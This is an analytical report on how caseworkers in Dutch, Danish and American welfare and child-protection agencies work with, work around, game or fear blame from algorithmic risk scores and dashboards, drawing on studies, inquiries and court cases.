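A dashboard can lead to unequal treatment even without a predictive model. Some coaches told Kersing that employers in the port of Rotterdam wanted men between 27 and 35 for heavy work, and that healthcare employers often looked for women without children, who could work outside office hours. Employers are not allowed to put such preferences in a job advertisement, but the coaches went along with them because a client who didn't fit would not get the job, and the employer might become less willing to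 take their clients. A dashboard with filters for age and gender lets coaches select clients on those grounds in a few seconds.

The practice is presumably older than the software, and here the coach makes the selection herself and knows why. Another coach pointed to a less deliberate exclusion. Single mothers with young children were visible and got plenty of help, but it was unclear whether any single fathers needed it. Only a few of Kersing's interviewees raised questions like these. Most saw the dashboard as a support that drew their attention to things that stood out.

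### The national benefits service

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the Dutch tax administration's benefits service used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. When the model flagged somebody, a civil servant had to review the case by hand, without any information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The reviewer therefore knew less about why a case had been selected than a work coach who filters her own list, and was in much the same position as an Allegheny County screener with an unexplained score of 16, except that the suspicion here was about money. This description of the procedure comes from a human rights organisation rather than from a caseworker who followed it.

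The model was part of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The service had stopped using the model in July 2020, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

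In 2023 a parliamentary inquiry questioned people from the service under oath, including Ms Van de Bospoort, who had sat on its management team from 2015 to 2019. She testified on 28 September that when she joined the service in late 2012, its office in The Hague had large teams, with perhaps 70 to 80 percent of staff coming from temporary employment agencies (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). Many team leaders were also outsiders, and people left quickly. The Utrecht office had smaller teams with mostly permanent staff, and the Hague office later moved towards that model.

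An MP asked whether the service had been driven by production and instructions, and she answered "absolutely". She thought there were good reasons for it. The service made eight million payments a month, the computer system was complicated, and temporary staff needed to be useful soon after they arrived. It also handed out work in batches, so one wrong way of handling a case could affect a whole group. But she felt the strict instructions took some responsibility away from caseworkers. They were closest to citizens and could see much better how decisions affected people, but the organisation made less use of this knowledge.

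Caseworkers also had little or no direct contact with the people who planned enforcement. Work orders and results passed through a separate production department. An evaluation she requested, written in about 2017, found that the service had too few ways of learning from the work. If caseworkers noticed that a certain kind of check produced almost nothing, the planners might not hear about it. When asked whether staff had enough room to raise concerns about the consequences for citizens, she described how her own view of the teams had developed and did not answer yes or no.

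Another witness, a Mr Veringmeier, had led the team that planned enforcement. He said in a second Tweede Kamer *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), of 2 October, that when he arrived in 2011 citizens were unable to follow the rules and made an enormous number of mistakes. People in the service took these mistakes for abuse, and citizens had to pay back large sums. His team developed the risk model around 2013 as part of an effort to prevent mistakes by checking applications earlier. He also stressed that only 20 of the service's roughly 1,200 staff worked in the team that investigated fraud. But we can't tell from that number how the other caseworkers treated a flagged application, and by his own account the service had earlier confused mistakes with abuse well outside any fraud team.

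The committee also questioned the service's director about the use of the model (Tweede Kamer, 2023). It then heard from a manager at the consultancy Deloitte, whom the service had hired from 2013 to 2016 to develop the model further (Tweede Kamer, 2023). All four witnesses had managed, planned or built the system, and none spoke as a caseworker who had reviewed applications with it. Caseworkers may have talked to the committee in private, since the inquiry's final report to the Tweede Kamer lists closed preliminary interviews.

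Kersing retells the story of one civil servant at the tax administration who did object. He warned that it was unfair to stop people's benefits automatically, without a proper explanation or considering whether the measure was proportionate. His superiors repeatedly dismissed his warnings, and someone told him he would never win against the government. The account is second-hand and his objection was to how the service stopped payments, so it reveals little about what it was like to work from a risk score. It does support Van de Bospoort's point that staff struggled to get their knowledge of the effects on citizens heard.

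Not all staff were worried about the citizens. Kersing also reports that internal emails, minutes and work instructions revealed racist assumptions among civil servants, and that in 2022 the responsible state secretary acknowledged institutional racism. These documents have an advantage over testimony because people wrote them at the time and not for a committee. They also make it harder to assume that caseworkers would have corrected the model if they had been given the reasons for its results, since some might have agreed with those reasons.

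### Rotterdam's invitations to an interview

Rotterdam had its own predictive model. According to *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the municipality's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model gave each person on benefits a score between 0 and 1 for the chance that their payments were unlawful. The city invited those with the highest scores to an interview, unless it had recently checked them. It built a new model every year and stopped using them at the beginning of 2022.

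Income consultants held these interviews. In September 2023 the city's executive told the council that they were periodic conversations, not fraud investigations (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023). Consultants may have seen them the same way, but the executive gave this description after the model had drawn heavy criticism. The conversations would also have been slightly strange to hold, because the consultant was supposed to treat them as routine even though the person was there because a model had ranked him among the most likely to be receiving money unlawfully.

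*Gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found too little coordination between the people who developed the city's algorithms and the people who used them. Nobody evaluated whether an algorithm worked better than older methods. A consultant who thought the model was sending her the wrong people may therefore have had no obvious way to get it corrected. When councillors wanted to know how the model worked, two data analysts explained it in technical sessions. Kersing notes that the analysts did not discuss what could happen to people whom the model wrongly ranked as high-risk.

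Claimants have spoken more openly. In December 2021 a Mrs Ceylan told a council committee that municipal staff had come to people's homes three at a time and gone through everything, including the laundry basket. She called case managers "control freaks" and wondered what they were doing digitally if this was what they did in person. Her complaint was about home checks, and she couldn't know whether a model had played any part in them.

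Since Rotterdam stopped using the model, caseworkers have again been one of the main sources of fraud suspicions. According to the executive's answers in Gemeente Rotterdam (2023), the city's fraud investigations start either from matching data files or from a report about a person, and the reports come mostly from residents and from staff such as income consultants and work coaches. So the work coach who spends a second meeting getting to know a client may also be the one who reports him. None of the role identities Kersing describes covers this part of the job, which must be especially uncomfortable for a client coach.

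### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker looks through every new application for benefits and can send suspicious ones to the investigations department. The city designed a model called Smart Check to eventually take over this first selection. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam, in the pilot from April to July 2023, the model labelled applications as worth investigating or not, and an enforcement employee then checked the label.

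A caseworker also reviewed each of the nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot. Reporters from *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and *Trouw* write in an article published by the Pulitzer Center that the model flagged more people than the city wanted and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. It was also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city ended the project in November 2023.

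The reporters had unusual access to the model and the people behind it, but they quote none of the caseworkers who reviewed applications alongside it. The project manager was proud of the tests and wanted another year to improve the model. A data scientist who had worked on it regretted that the city had simply gone back to the old process. An advocate for claimants feared that such a system would let officials hide behind "digital walls" and make the work easy for them. Only the caseworkers could say whether they expected that. They would also have had reason to wonder what would be left of their job, since the model was meant to replace part of it.

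Harry Bodaar comes closest to speaking for the benefits staff. He was a social worker and then a fraud investigator before he became a policy adviser to the city and helped develop Smart Check. He recalled that the department visited every applicant at home until 2007. More than half of its investigations of applications still found nothing wrong, and he said that in those cases the city might have "wrongly harassed people". He hoped the model would limit checks to the applicants who needed them. This is a more sympathetic reason for wanting a fraud model than saving money, and his years as an investigator make it believable. But by the time of the pilot, he was one of the people responsible for the project and no longer decided on applications himself.

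While developing Smart Check, the city examined which applicants caseworkers had wrongly flagged. These were more often women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. When Smart Check ended, the caseworkers went back to making the first selection alone. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

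## How do caseworkers work around the tools or resist them?

Some of Rotterdam's work coaches filled in dashboard fields just to keep their names off a weekly list. Caseworkers who use other tools have gone further and changed their answers to get the result they wanted. Many tools calculate a score from what the caseworker enters, so a caseworker who knows how the office will act on a score can choose answers to produce it. Practices like these are workarounds, which are informal ways of getting the job done by avoiding the tool, adjusting it or doing as little as possible to meet its requirements. Caseworkers usually changed an answer because it was the quickest way to get something for a client, though researchers often treat workarounds as resistance.

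### Editing the answers in Wisconsin

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives the fullest account of this. It is based on a two-year study of a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that works under contract with the state. State workers investigate reports of maltreatment and refer confirmed cases to the agency, whose staff arrange services and foster homes and recommend next steps to the court. Saxena observed 80 team meetings, and the researchers interviewed 20 people. Only two were case managers, who visit the families, because the researchers wanted experienced staff and most case managers quit within two years. The evidence about editing therefore comes largely from supervisors and consultants, who see many cases but probably fill in fewer of the forms.

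The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) form frustrated the caseworkers more than any other form. It has 104 items in eight domains, and its designers meant it to help the people around a child share information and plan the child's care. Policymakers later began using the answers to decide which mental health services the child gets, which of five levels of foster care the child needs, and how much the state pays the foster parents. Foster parents at the higher levels have more training, and the state pays more for children with greater needs.

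Suppose a ten-year-old boy moves in with foster parents in March. Within 30 days, his caseworker asks them how he has behaved over the past month and enters their answers in the system. He has been hitting other children and hardly sleeping, so the assessment results in individual therapy, a high level of foster care and a payment of $1,500. The foster parents take him to every session and sign him up for football. When the caseworker repeats the assessment in September, he is sleeping and has stopped hitting, so accurate answers would lower his level of need and the payment. His foster parents say they can't keep him for less. The caseworker has few other good homes to offer and thinks another move would set him back, so she marks some of the answers higher than she should. The payment stays the same and the boy keeps his home. But the same answers also determine his services, so he continues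 with therapy he may not need, and the state's record wrongly shows that he hasn't improved.

The boy is invented, but staff described each part of this process. One supervisor complained that devoted foster parents could end up being paid half as much as those who made no effort, because the children in their care got better. Data specialists at the agency showed Saxena and Guha cases in which the payment had kept rising.

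Caseworkers also changed CANS scores for other reasons. The form covers only the past 30 days, but one child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to provide full-time care. Staff expected this and raised the scores beforehand. Some foster parents took in several children as a business and pressed case managers for the same payment they had received for the last child. Raising the depressed child's scores corrected a gap in the form, but raising scores under this pressure may have recorded needs that didn't exist, and no one could tell the difference from the scores alone.

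Caseworkers sometimes had to change a child's CANS scores to match the available places. If CANS recommended a residential care centre and none had an opening, staff adjusted the scores and placed the child in a group home or foster home that was poorly equipped for the child's needs. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to change scores without raising suspicion.

Staff who agreed that CANS was flawed didn't always see the same flaws. A clinical therapist pointed out that children often behave worse when therapy begins, because they have started to face what happened to them, so a worse score can be a good sign. The caseworkers didn't know about this concern, so they would not have corrected the form for it, as they could for a holiday depression they remembered.

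Even answers that caseworkers don't deliberately change can be biased. Saxena and Guha cite an earlier study in which therapists found more mental health needs with CANS than caseworkers did. The therapists were better trained to assess these needs, but they also earned money from treating them. For caseworkers, each need they found meant more phone calls and appointments to arrange.

### A tool that staff left alone

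The same agency had built its own tool, 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"). A team meets to discuss a child and scores seven areas, including the child's trauma, what triggers it, the child's relationships and the support available to caregivers. Supervisors track the scores over time rather than using them to make predictions. If the score for regulation falls, meaning the child is losing control of strong emotions more often, the team consults a clinical supervisor and agrees on what to do.

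Staff mostly liked 7ei, and Saxena and Guha report no editing of its scores. They credit the theory of trauma behind it, the training and the time the agency set aside for meetings. These probably helped, but a simpler explanation is that caseworkers had nothing to gain by inflating a score, since no payment or placement depended on it. Staff may also have praised the tool partly out of loyalty, since the agency's leaders had created it and many interviewees were senior. Saxena and Guha write that 7ei led to better outcomes for families, but their evidence is what staff told them.

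Allegheny County's designers withheld details of their model because they feared this kind of editing. That fear seems reasonable given Wisconsin's experience with CANS, where staff could see every item and used that knowledge to get the results they wanted. But the team that scored 7ei could see its items too. Knowing how a score works makes gaming possible, and staff had a reason to game CANS because money and placements depended on it.

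### Words that stay out of the file

Danish job-centre staff left much of what they thought about a person out of the record. For *We Would Never Write That Down*, Petersen, Christensen and colleagues (2021) spent four weeks in a large job centre in the Copenhagen region between autumn 2018 and spring 2019, observing and interviewing seven caseworkers who dealt with people on cash benefits.

The law gave these caseworkers two categories for most of their clients. Clients who could take a full-time job within three months were "ready to work", or 2.2 in the office's shorthand, and had to apply for at least two jobs a week. Clients with problems besides unemployment were 2.3 and needed other help first. Other Danish caseworkers called these groups job-ready and activity-ready. A caseworker could put someone in 2.3 only with documents such as medical records, which could take months to arrive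 or never come. One said, "You have to be almost dead before you can become a 2.3". Another had a client who was registered as ready to work but had not had a job for eight years.

The categories told caseworkers about a person's rights and duties but little about the person, so they added words of their own:

| What staff called them | Whom they meant |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "light" 2.2s | People who could work, including some whom staff considered lazy |
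| "Heavy" or "bad" 2.2s | People who didn't fit the category, had been there for years or smelled of alcohol |
| "Coming" 2.3s | People still waiting for the documents they needed |
| "Best" 2.3s | People who were willing to work and close to being ready |
| "Heavy" or "permanent" 2.3s | People with mental illness or addictions, and people whom staff found difficult or aggressive |

These words helped managers and colleagues give a case to someone who was good with addiction, or avoid sending a violent client to an unprepared caseworker. The caseworker who ran a job skills course invited only the "best" 2.3s. Another had a "heavy" 2.2, called Lene in the study, who found it hard to get up in the morning. The caseworker told her to apply for two jobs every two weeks, knowing that this was half the legal minimum. The caseworker thought that reporting Lene for a sanction would only have made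 her snap.

Staff passed these descriptions on by word of mouth and kept them out of the file, mainly because clients have the right to read what caseworkers write about them, and nobody wants to read that they are "heavy". Staff also feared that a written label would outlast the behaviour it described. One had taken over the case of a man whom a colleague had called aggressive, and did not find him aggressive at all.

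These are decent reasons, but leaving judgments out of the file also puts the client at a disadvantage. The right to see a file lets people dispute what is in it, but a man whom the office considers lazy can't dispute that label if it isn't written down. Someone left off the list for the job-skills course also can't find out that a caseworker didn't consider her one of the "best". Keeping a label out of the file may stop it from becoming permanent, but other caseworkers can still act on it. Petersen and colleagues set out to understand the caseworkers' reasons rather than judge them, so they did not check whether clients with similar problems got similar treatment.

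### What a model would learn from the job centre's files

While the researchers observed the job centre, computer scientists on the same project tried to predict from its anonymised records which clients would not find a job within a year. They wanted to use clients' movements between the two match groups, but the reason caseworkers most often recorded for ending someone's time in a group was "other" or "change to other match group", which didn't show whether the person had found work.

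Caseworkers hadn't written "heavy" in every relevant file, so the model lacked some of what they knew about people at the start. The developers also had incomplete records of who later got a job. Both gaps made prediction harder, and filling one wouldn't have filled the other.

The missing labels could also lead a model to the wrong conclusion. The caseworker had invited people to the job-skills course because she thought they were the closest to working, but the files would not show this. If most people who took the course found work and most other 2.3s did not, a model trained on the files would associate the course with getting a job, and an office might then send everyone on it.

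A model might recover some of this from other data. For example, years out of work could partly stand in for "heavy". Petersen and colleagues doubt this would be reliable, because they don't know whether caseworkers consider everyone with a long spell of unemployment heavy, or why. Adding the words themselves wouldn't clearly improve the model, since it would then also learn from caseworkers' descriptions of clients as lazy or unpleasant.

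The caseworkers knew the municipality planned to introduce AI, and they disliked the idea of predicting people's futures because they saw people change. A system without their informal knowledge could not make useful predictions, which suited them. But they would have had good reason to keep words like "psychopath" out of a client's file even if nobody had proposed an algorithm.

### Two accounts of the same family

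Caseworkers in Washington State recorded their view of each family both in written notes and as scores on the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a form that more than 30 states have adopted. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared the notes with the scores for 2,000 child protection cases. The data came from a federally funded project that reported in 2002, whose researchers had turned the notes into numerical codes.

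The form rates risks from 0 (none) to 5 (high). The comparison counted two kinds of mismatch: notes that described at least a moderate risk when the form had "no risk", and the reverse.

| Risk | Share of cases with the risk in the notes but "no risk" on the form | Share of cases without the risk in the notes but with it on the form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | Not reported |
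| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional state | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child unable to protect itself | 2.3% | 45.4% |

Except in the last row, the form tended to leave out risks that the caseworker had described in the notes. In nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form showed no such risk.

The numbers don't show which account was right, since the same caseworker usually produced both. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the form may not have fitted caseworkers' concerns, the situation may have changed during the investigation, or caseworkers may have remembered events differently when they wrote their notes. In one of their examples, a caseworker records sexual abuse on the form but no continuing risk in the notes, because the main caregiver has protected the child. That can explain why a form would show more risk than the notes,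 but in most mismatches the notes showed more risk.

Some caseworkers may also have lowered scores on purpose. An overall rating of 2 or less led to a light investigation that did not require anyone to meet the child, so a low rating could save a busy caseworker a visit. The comparison can't show whether anyone did this. It is better evidence that a completed form can differ greatly from what a caseworker thinks than that caseworkers were working around the form.

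Opinions about parents affected the form as well. In a statistical model of the overall risk rating, the strongest predictor was the caseworker's score for how well the parent cooperated with the agency. Each additional point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a case counting as risky by about 1.5. Caseworkers scored cooperation without asking the parent, and those who gave a parent a bad score for it also tended to give bad scores for parenting skills and nurturance. A mother may argue with her caseworker because the caseworker was rude, so arguing doesn't necessarily mean she is a danger to her child. The overall rating was also a caseworker's judgement, so the result shows how these judgements are related and doesn't show that uncooperative parents harm their children more.

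Models trained on the notes instead can also predict poorly. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used records of up to 277 families at a Midwestern agency to predict whether children would go back to their parents. The best model that used only assessment scores was right 86 percent of the time overall, but it identified only 17 percent of the cases in which the child did not go back. The best model that used only the notes identified 36 percent of those cases, which is still fewer than the half that tossing a coin would have identified. The notes contained more information about what happened in each case, but the outcome also depended on the courts.

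### Five ways of not going along

Researchers who study police officers, judges and journalists have names for some of these practices. Angèle Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares newsrooms with criminal courts and finds that people in both limited the effect of algorithms on their work through foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Brayne and Christin, in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), found foot-dragging again in a police department and a criminal court, along with efforts to obscure data. Symbolic compliance and outright refusal complete the range. Welfare offices offer an example of each:

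| Practice | What the worker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic compliance | Completes the required steps but gives the result no weight | Rotterdam coaches who filled in files to avoid a manager's questions |
| Foot-dragging | Delays using the tool or does so slowly | Rotterdam coaches who put off registrations while waiting for promised help |
| Gaming | Changes what goes in to control what comes out | Wisconsin staff who raised CANS scores to keep a foster home |
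| Open criticism | Tells managers, designers or the public what is wrong | Allegheny screeners who asked the county to include the caller's allegations |
| Refusal | Won't use the tool although the office expects it | The few Rotterdam client coaches who would not use the dashboard |

Some of these practices are easier for managers to notice than others. Refusal and criticism are obvious, and foot-dragging shows up as missing data. Gaming is the hardest to see because a form with altered answers looks exactly like one completed conscientiously.

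Some behaviour that looks similar doesn't belong in the table. The procedure allows supervisors in Allegheny County to override a high score. Danish caseworkers who never opened the national profiling tool were free to ignore it. The Allegheny screeners who removed a father from a referral and ran the score again were changing the input, as people do when they game a tool, but they wanted to learn how the model worked. The unwritten labels in the Danish job centre are harder to classify. They resemble the obscuring of data that Brayne and Christin describe, but the job centre had never asked its staff to record who was "heavy".

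Brayne and Christin also found that discretion had moved to less visible parts of the organisation. The same thing happened in Wisconsin, where CANS took away some of the caseworkers' formal choice over payments and placements, as Bovens and Zouridis would have expected. Caseworkers got part of it back when they decided how to score a child's behaviour.

### Does "resistance" describe it?

In Douglas County, Colorado, Wildeman and his co-authors found no principled resistance to the risk score. Teams didn't treat the tool as a threat to their authority, and they twice reversed a decision to screen out a referral because of a high score. But some screeners in Allegheny County flatly rejected the idea that a forecast could justify a child protection visit.

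The best explanation for the difference may be how much the score constrained decisions. A team in Douglas County could disagree with a score of 19 and go on to the next referral, while in Allegheny a 19 came with a default decision. People have less reason to oppose a score they can freely ignore. The Wisconsin agency fits this pattern, since its staff altered only the scores that determined payments.

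The Colorado tool's newness matters less. In a longer trial, staff might have seen more bad scores to be angry about, but any suspicion might also have faded, as it did among many of Rotterdam's coaches.

The cameras are a more serious problem, because the teams might have kept hostile opinions to themselves. One Douglas County caseworker remarked that the research was "why they're watching us". Wildeman and his co-authors think the teams are unlikely to have held back, because the workers chatted freely about their personal interests. That is weak evidence, since people can chat about their weekend and still be careful about criticising a project their managers support. Some workers also admitted on camera that they hadn't read the training materials, which is better evidence that they spoke openly.

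The studies also gave caseworkers different opportunities to object. In Allegheny, researchers asked screeners for their opinions. The Colorado recordings show teams trying to get through a list of referrals, which they could do without discussing whether counties should score families at all. Some Douglas workers might have objected on principle if anyone had asked them.

Wildeman and his co-authors add that caseworkers have short careers and little power compared with judges. Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing risk assessment tool. But the Douglas teams, who lack a judge's status, also set aside many scores. Status probably affects whether people feel safe announcing their opposition more than it affects whether they follow the score.

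"Resistance" is a poor word for gaming a tool, because the caseworker is relying on the tool to get what she wants. A caseworker who raises a CANS score to keep a boy in his foster home needs the state to act on that score, even if she dislikes the form.

A program director in Wisconsin objected to the word "gaming". She said government policies contradict each other and caseworkers exist to make sense of them, so bending CANS to work for people was no different from interpreting any other policy. This is close to Lipsky's view of street-level work. Her argument is convincing for items that call for judgement, such as how serious a child's anxiety is, where two honest caseworkers might choose different scores, but not for reporting symptoms that a child no longer has, which misstates a fact.

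The job-centre staff in Denmark came closest to principled resistance. They kept their judgements out of the file for moral reasons and were glad that a predictive system would not have access to them. But they had not been given such a system to use, and they objected just as much to putting these judgements in any record.

### Whom a workaround protects

A caseworker who bends a rule for one client can't easily make sure that the next client gets the same treatment. Lene kept her benefits because her caseworker thought a sanction would do more harm than good. A stricter caseworker could have stopped them over the same missing applications. Clients whom staff find sympathetic are likely to gain the most from this leniency, and staff in the job centre kept their opinions of clients out of the file.

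The child who became depressed every holiday season is an easier case. The caseworkers knew something specific that the form could not include, other people could have confirmed it, and the child needed the extra care. Even here, the next caseworker would have needed a short explanation beside the altered score to know that the child was not yet ill. But the workaround depended on leaving the change unexplained, because a caseworker who explained it might have had the payment refused.

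Secret workarounds also keep agencies from fixing the problems that cause them. When a Wisconsin caseworker lowers a child's recorded needs to match the only home with a free bed, the placement looks suitable and the shortage of residential care doesn't appear in the state's data. Allegheny County, by contrast, can count how often supervisors override high scores and ask whether the default is wrong.

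## Do caseworkers fear being blamed?

Counting overrides can help an agency improve a default, but workers in Allegheny County suspected that their managers also counted them to catch staff who disagreed with the tool too often. Fear of looking disobedient is different from fear of being blamed for a child's death, and a worker can have both in an office that has never punished anyone. There is good evidence that managers monitor overrides and that workers are afraid, but very little that agencies punish workers for how they used a score.

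### The monthly override meeting

An analytics team in the Allegheny department held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Some workers interviewed by Kawakami and colleagues had attended one, and others had only heard about them. Nobody knew for sure whether the team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but workers felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said somebody was watching to make sure staff assigned most high-risk cases for investigation.

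One supervisor described how fear of blame affected decisions. When a family's records produce a high score but the allegation is mild and there is no sign of danger, the screener asks whether she has to recommend an investigation. The supervisor talks it through with her because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". The researchers printed this remark without the usual speaker code, a precaution they took with a few sensitive quotations. Some screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed a score against their own judgement.

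Screeners could feel this pressure even when a score was too low to trigger the official default. The researchers watched one screener change a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score that fell short of the default. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it."

Supervisors may follow a score to avoid blame, or simply to avoid paperwork. Anyone who overrides the default has to write an explanation, which the designers hoped would make people stop and think. Workers found this tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get replies to their criticism, some struck them as dismissive or even hostile. They thought they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had got used to it and partly because they had given up on improving it.

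None of this shows that the county had a quota. It is normal for managers to check sometimes whether staff follow an official default, and Kawakami and colleagues don't mention managers disciplining anyone for overriding it. But workers who don't know the limit on overrides have to guess, and a nervous worker will probably guess low.

### Complaints from investigators

Investigators, by contrast, pushed for the office to screen in fewer referrals, because each one adds to an investigator's workload. One screener thought the county would need at least 50 percent more investigators if the office simply followed the tool.

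A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that investigators had complained about high-risk cases the supervisor had screened in under pressure from managers. The supervisor found this "tricky" because investigators don't see the score, which made it hard to explain to them why they had to visit the family. While the researchers watched, the same supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13 to avoid burdening the investigators.

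A score of 13 is below the high-risk default, so that decision would not have counted as an override at the monthly meeting. For mid-range scores, a supervisor may therefore give more weight to investigators' complaints than to the analytics team. This could spare some families a pointless visit, but it could also leave a child unvisited because the office is busy.

The researchers heard about the complaints from the supervisor and did not interview investigators. Some investigators may have been unhappy about their overall workload rather than particular decisions.

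### Milder worries in other offices

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, did not have to act on the score, and they seem to have worried less about ignoring it. Wildeman and his co-authors report one discussion in which a team wanted to screen out a referral but feared that a supervisor would reverse the decision "because of the score", which would have been annoying but hardly a punishment.

One of the two decisions the Douglas teams changed is harder to interpret. The team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker said "I don't feel comfortable" and thought somebody should talk to the family, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the other referral. The caseworker may have been worried about the child, about taking the blame, or both.

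In the two counties that Farley and colleagues studied, supervisors in particular saw the tool as a compelling source of accountability. A supervisor may like a score because it helps justify her own decisions or check her team's, and caseworkers would probably feel differently about these two uses.

Danish and Dutch workers talked less about blame in the studies described so far, but those studies were mostly about other questions. Rotterdam's work coaches feared monitoring early on, but they were worried about missing data and low figures. Danish caseworkers were mostly free to set a score or rating aside, so they had less to fear. The witnesses in the Dutch benefits scandal did not describe caseworkers getting into trouble for disagreeing with the risk model.

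### A fear older than the Allegheny tool

American child protection workers feared blame long before Allegheny County introduced its tool. For *Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (2011), Scherz spent six months in 2005 and 2006 in an urban Californian department and interviewed 37 people. The department wanted staff to bring fewer children into foster care. A supervisor whom Scherz calls Bernadette O'Connell supported this, but feared being blamed if a child died at home as a result. She said that if you leave a child with the family and something happens, "the finger gets pointed at you".

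O'Connell's fear came from two conflicting aims. Workers may be accused of breaking up a family if they remove a child, or end up in the newspaper if they don't and the child dies. She wanted the agency to say what level of risk it accepted and the public to acknowledge what might follow. The department already used scored forms, including one with 23 yes-or-no questions, so the fear in this county did not predate all such tools. But she attributed it to the media and unclear policy, not to the forms.

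Fear of blame may also help explain why agencies buy such tools. Saxena and Guha note that agencies face severe criticism both for harming children by removing them and for failing to remove children who then die, and that this criticism has added to the pressure to adopt algorithms.

In New Mexico, an older fear of blame became connected to the algorithmic tool. The state's child protection department hired the consultancy Collaborative Safety to review five child deaths from 2021. The consultancy's report describes nearly ten hours of discussion with staff who had worked on the cases, followed by three days with people from the front line up to the executives (Collaborative Safety, 2022). Staff spoke of a "culture of fear", and people closer to a case were more afraid. They knew that the department had disciplined workers or removed them from their positions after earlier tragedies, and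 they thought the same could happen to them.

The consultants list several kinds of defensive practice that followed, including time spent on reducing personal liability and a fear of contradicting assessment tools. New Mexico's safety assessment is a checklist that classifies a child as safe, safe with a plan, or unsafe. When the result was "safe", some workers still had serious concerns but thought they could not act on them.

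The pressure in New Mexico differs from the one in Allegheny County. Fear of a child's death normally gives a worker a reason to intervene, but a worker who is afraid to contradict the tool will follow its result, which could mean leaving a child in a home that worried her.

Collaborative Safety doesn't report how many workers felt this way. The company has an interest in the finding, because it sells reviews that avoid blaming individuals. In a handout published by the Wisconsin legislature, it argues that firing staff can make agencies less safe because the remaining employees hide their problems. Some independent evidence of the fear comes from a former worker who criticised the tool to the news site Coda Story and asked to remain anonymous because she feared retaliation.

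A formal review can be hard on workers even if nobody punishes them. Garcia (2022), in *Almost everything else goes to the wayside*, recommends giving caseworkers fewer cases after a child's death, along with guidance and time to prepare for the fatality review.

### A supervisor charged after an override

The closest thing to a documented punishment for an override is a criminal case in Los Angeles, described in the California Court of Appeal's *Bom v. Superior Court* (2020). The case involved a form that workers filled in, not a score computed from linked records.

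In October 2012 a teacher called the hotline after a seven-year-old boy, Gabriel, told her that his mother hit him with a belt buckle. An investigator and her supervisor handled the case for three months and then passed it to a unit that offered voluntary help. In March 2013 the mother refused further services, and the social worker in that unit recommended closing the case. The social worker's risk assessment still came out as "high", although her answers were favourable to the mother. Under the department's rules, a high-risk case could be closed only with a supervisor's "discretionary override". Her supervisor lowered the level to "moderate", writing that the mother was providing a safe and nurturing home. About six weeks after the case closed, Gabriel died of injuries inflicted by his mother and her boyfriend.

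Prosecutors charged all four workers with felony child abuse and falsifying public records. A judge set bail at $100,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social workers charged with child abuse in case involving torture and killing* (2016). The appeal court ended the prosecution in January 2020, nearly four years later. The Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services said it respected the decision (*Statement from the Department of Children and Family Services*).

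Prosecutors charged the supervisor, who had overridden the tool, and three other people who had not overridden anything. They based the charges partly on statements in the safety assessment that they considered false, so the case doesn't show that the supervisor was charged because of the override. The court threw out the charges because the workers had no legal duty to control the abusers, did not have care or custody of Gabriel, and were not officers under the law on public records. It did not decide whether the override was reasonable, but it warned that criminal liability for discretionary decisions would encourage social workers to think about their own liability instead of the child's interests.

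After another death in Los Angeles, that of 11-year-old Yonatan Aguilar, some of the blame went to the county's form-based risk tool. The tool had rated him high-risk four times, but the county never opened a case. Two members of the county's elected board then proposed that the agency re-evaluate how it dealt with risk. *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Social Change, agreed that the tool deserved questioning. But the ratings had at least given a warning, so the problem may have been what the county did with them.

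### One high score, four outcomes

Suppose a neighbour calls the Allegheny hotline because a ten-year-old boy is often alone for an hour after school. The family has a long history with the county, and the score is 19. The screener thinks the allegation is mild and recommends screening it out. Her supervisor agrees but must choose between following the default and overriding it.

| Decision and result | Who would probably have to answer | Evidence | Inference |
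|---|---|---|---|
| Followed, no harm | The supervisor, to an annoyed investigator | An Allegheny supervisor described such complaints | Nobody outside the office would question the decision |
| Followed, child later harmed | The investigator and whoever closed the case | In Los Angeles, prosecutors charged the workers who handled Gabriel's case after the hotline, not the screener who took the call | Allegheny would treat its staff the same way |
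| Overridden, no harm | The supervisor, to managers | Overrides need a written reason, and workers described the monthly meetings | A single override would attract attention |
| Overridden, child later harmed | The supervisor, and perhaps the screener | In Los Angeles, one of the workers charged had overridden a "high" rating | An override of a score from linked records would lead to similar blame |

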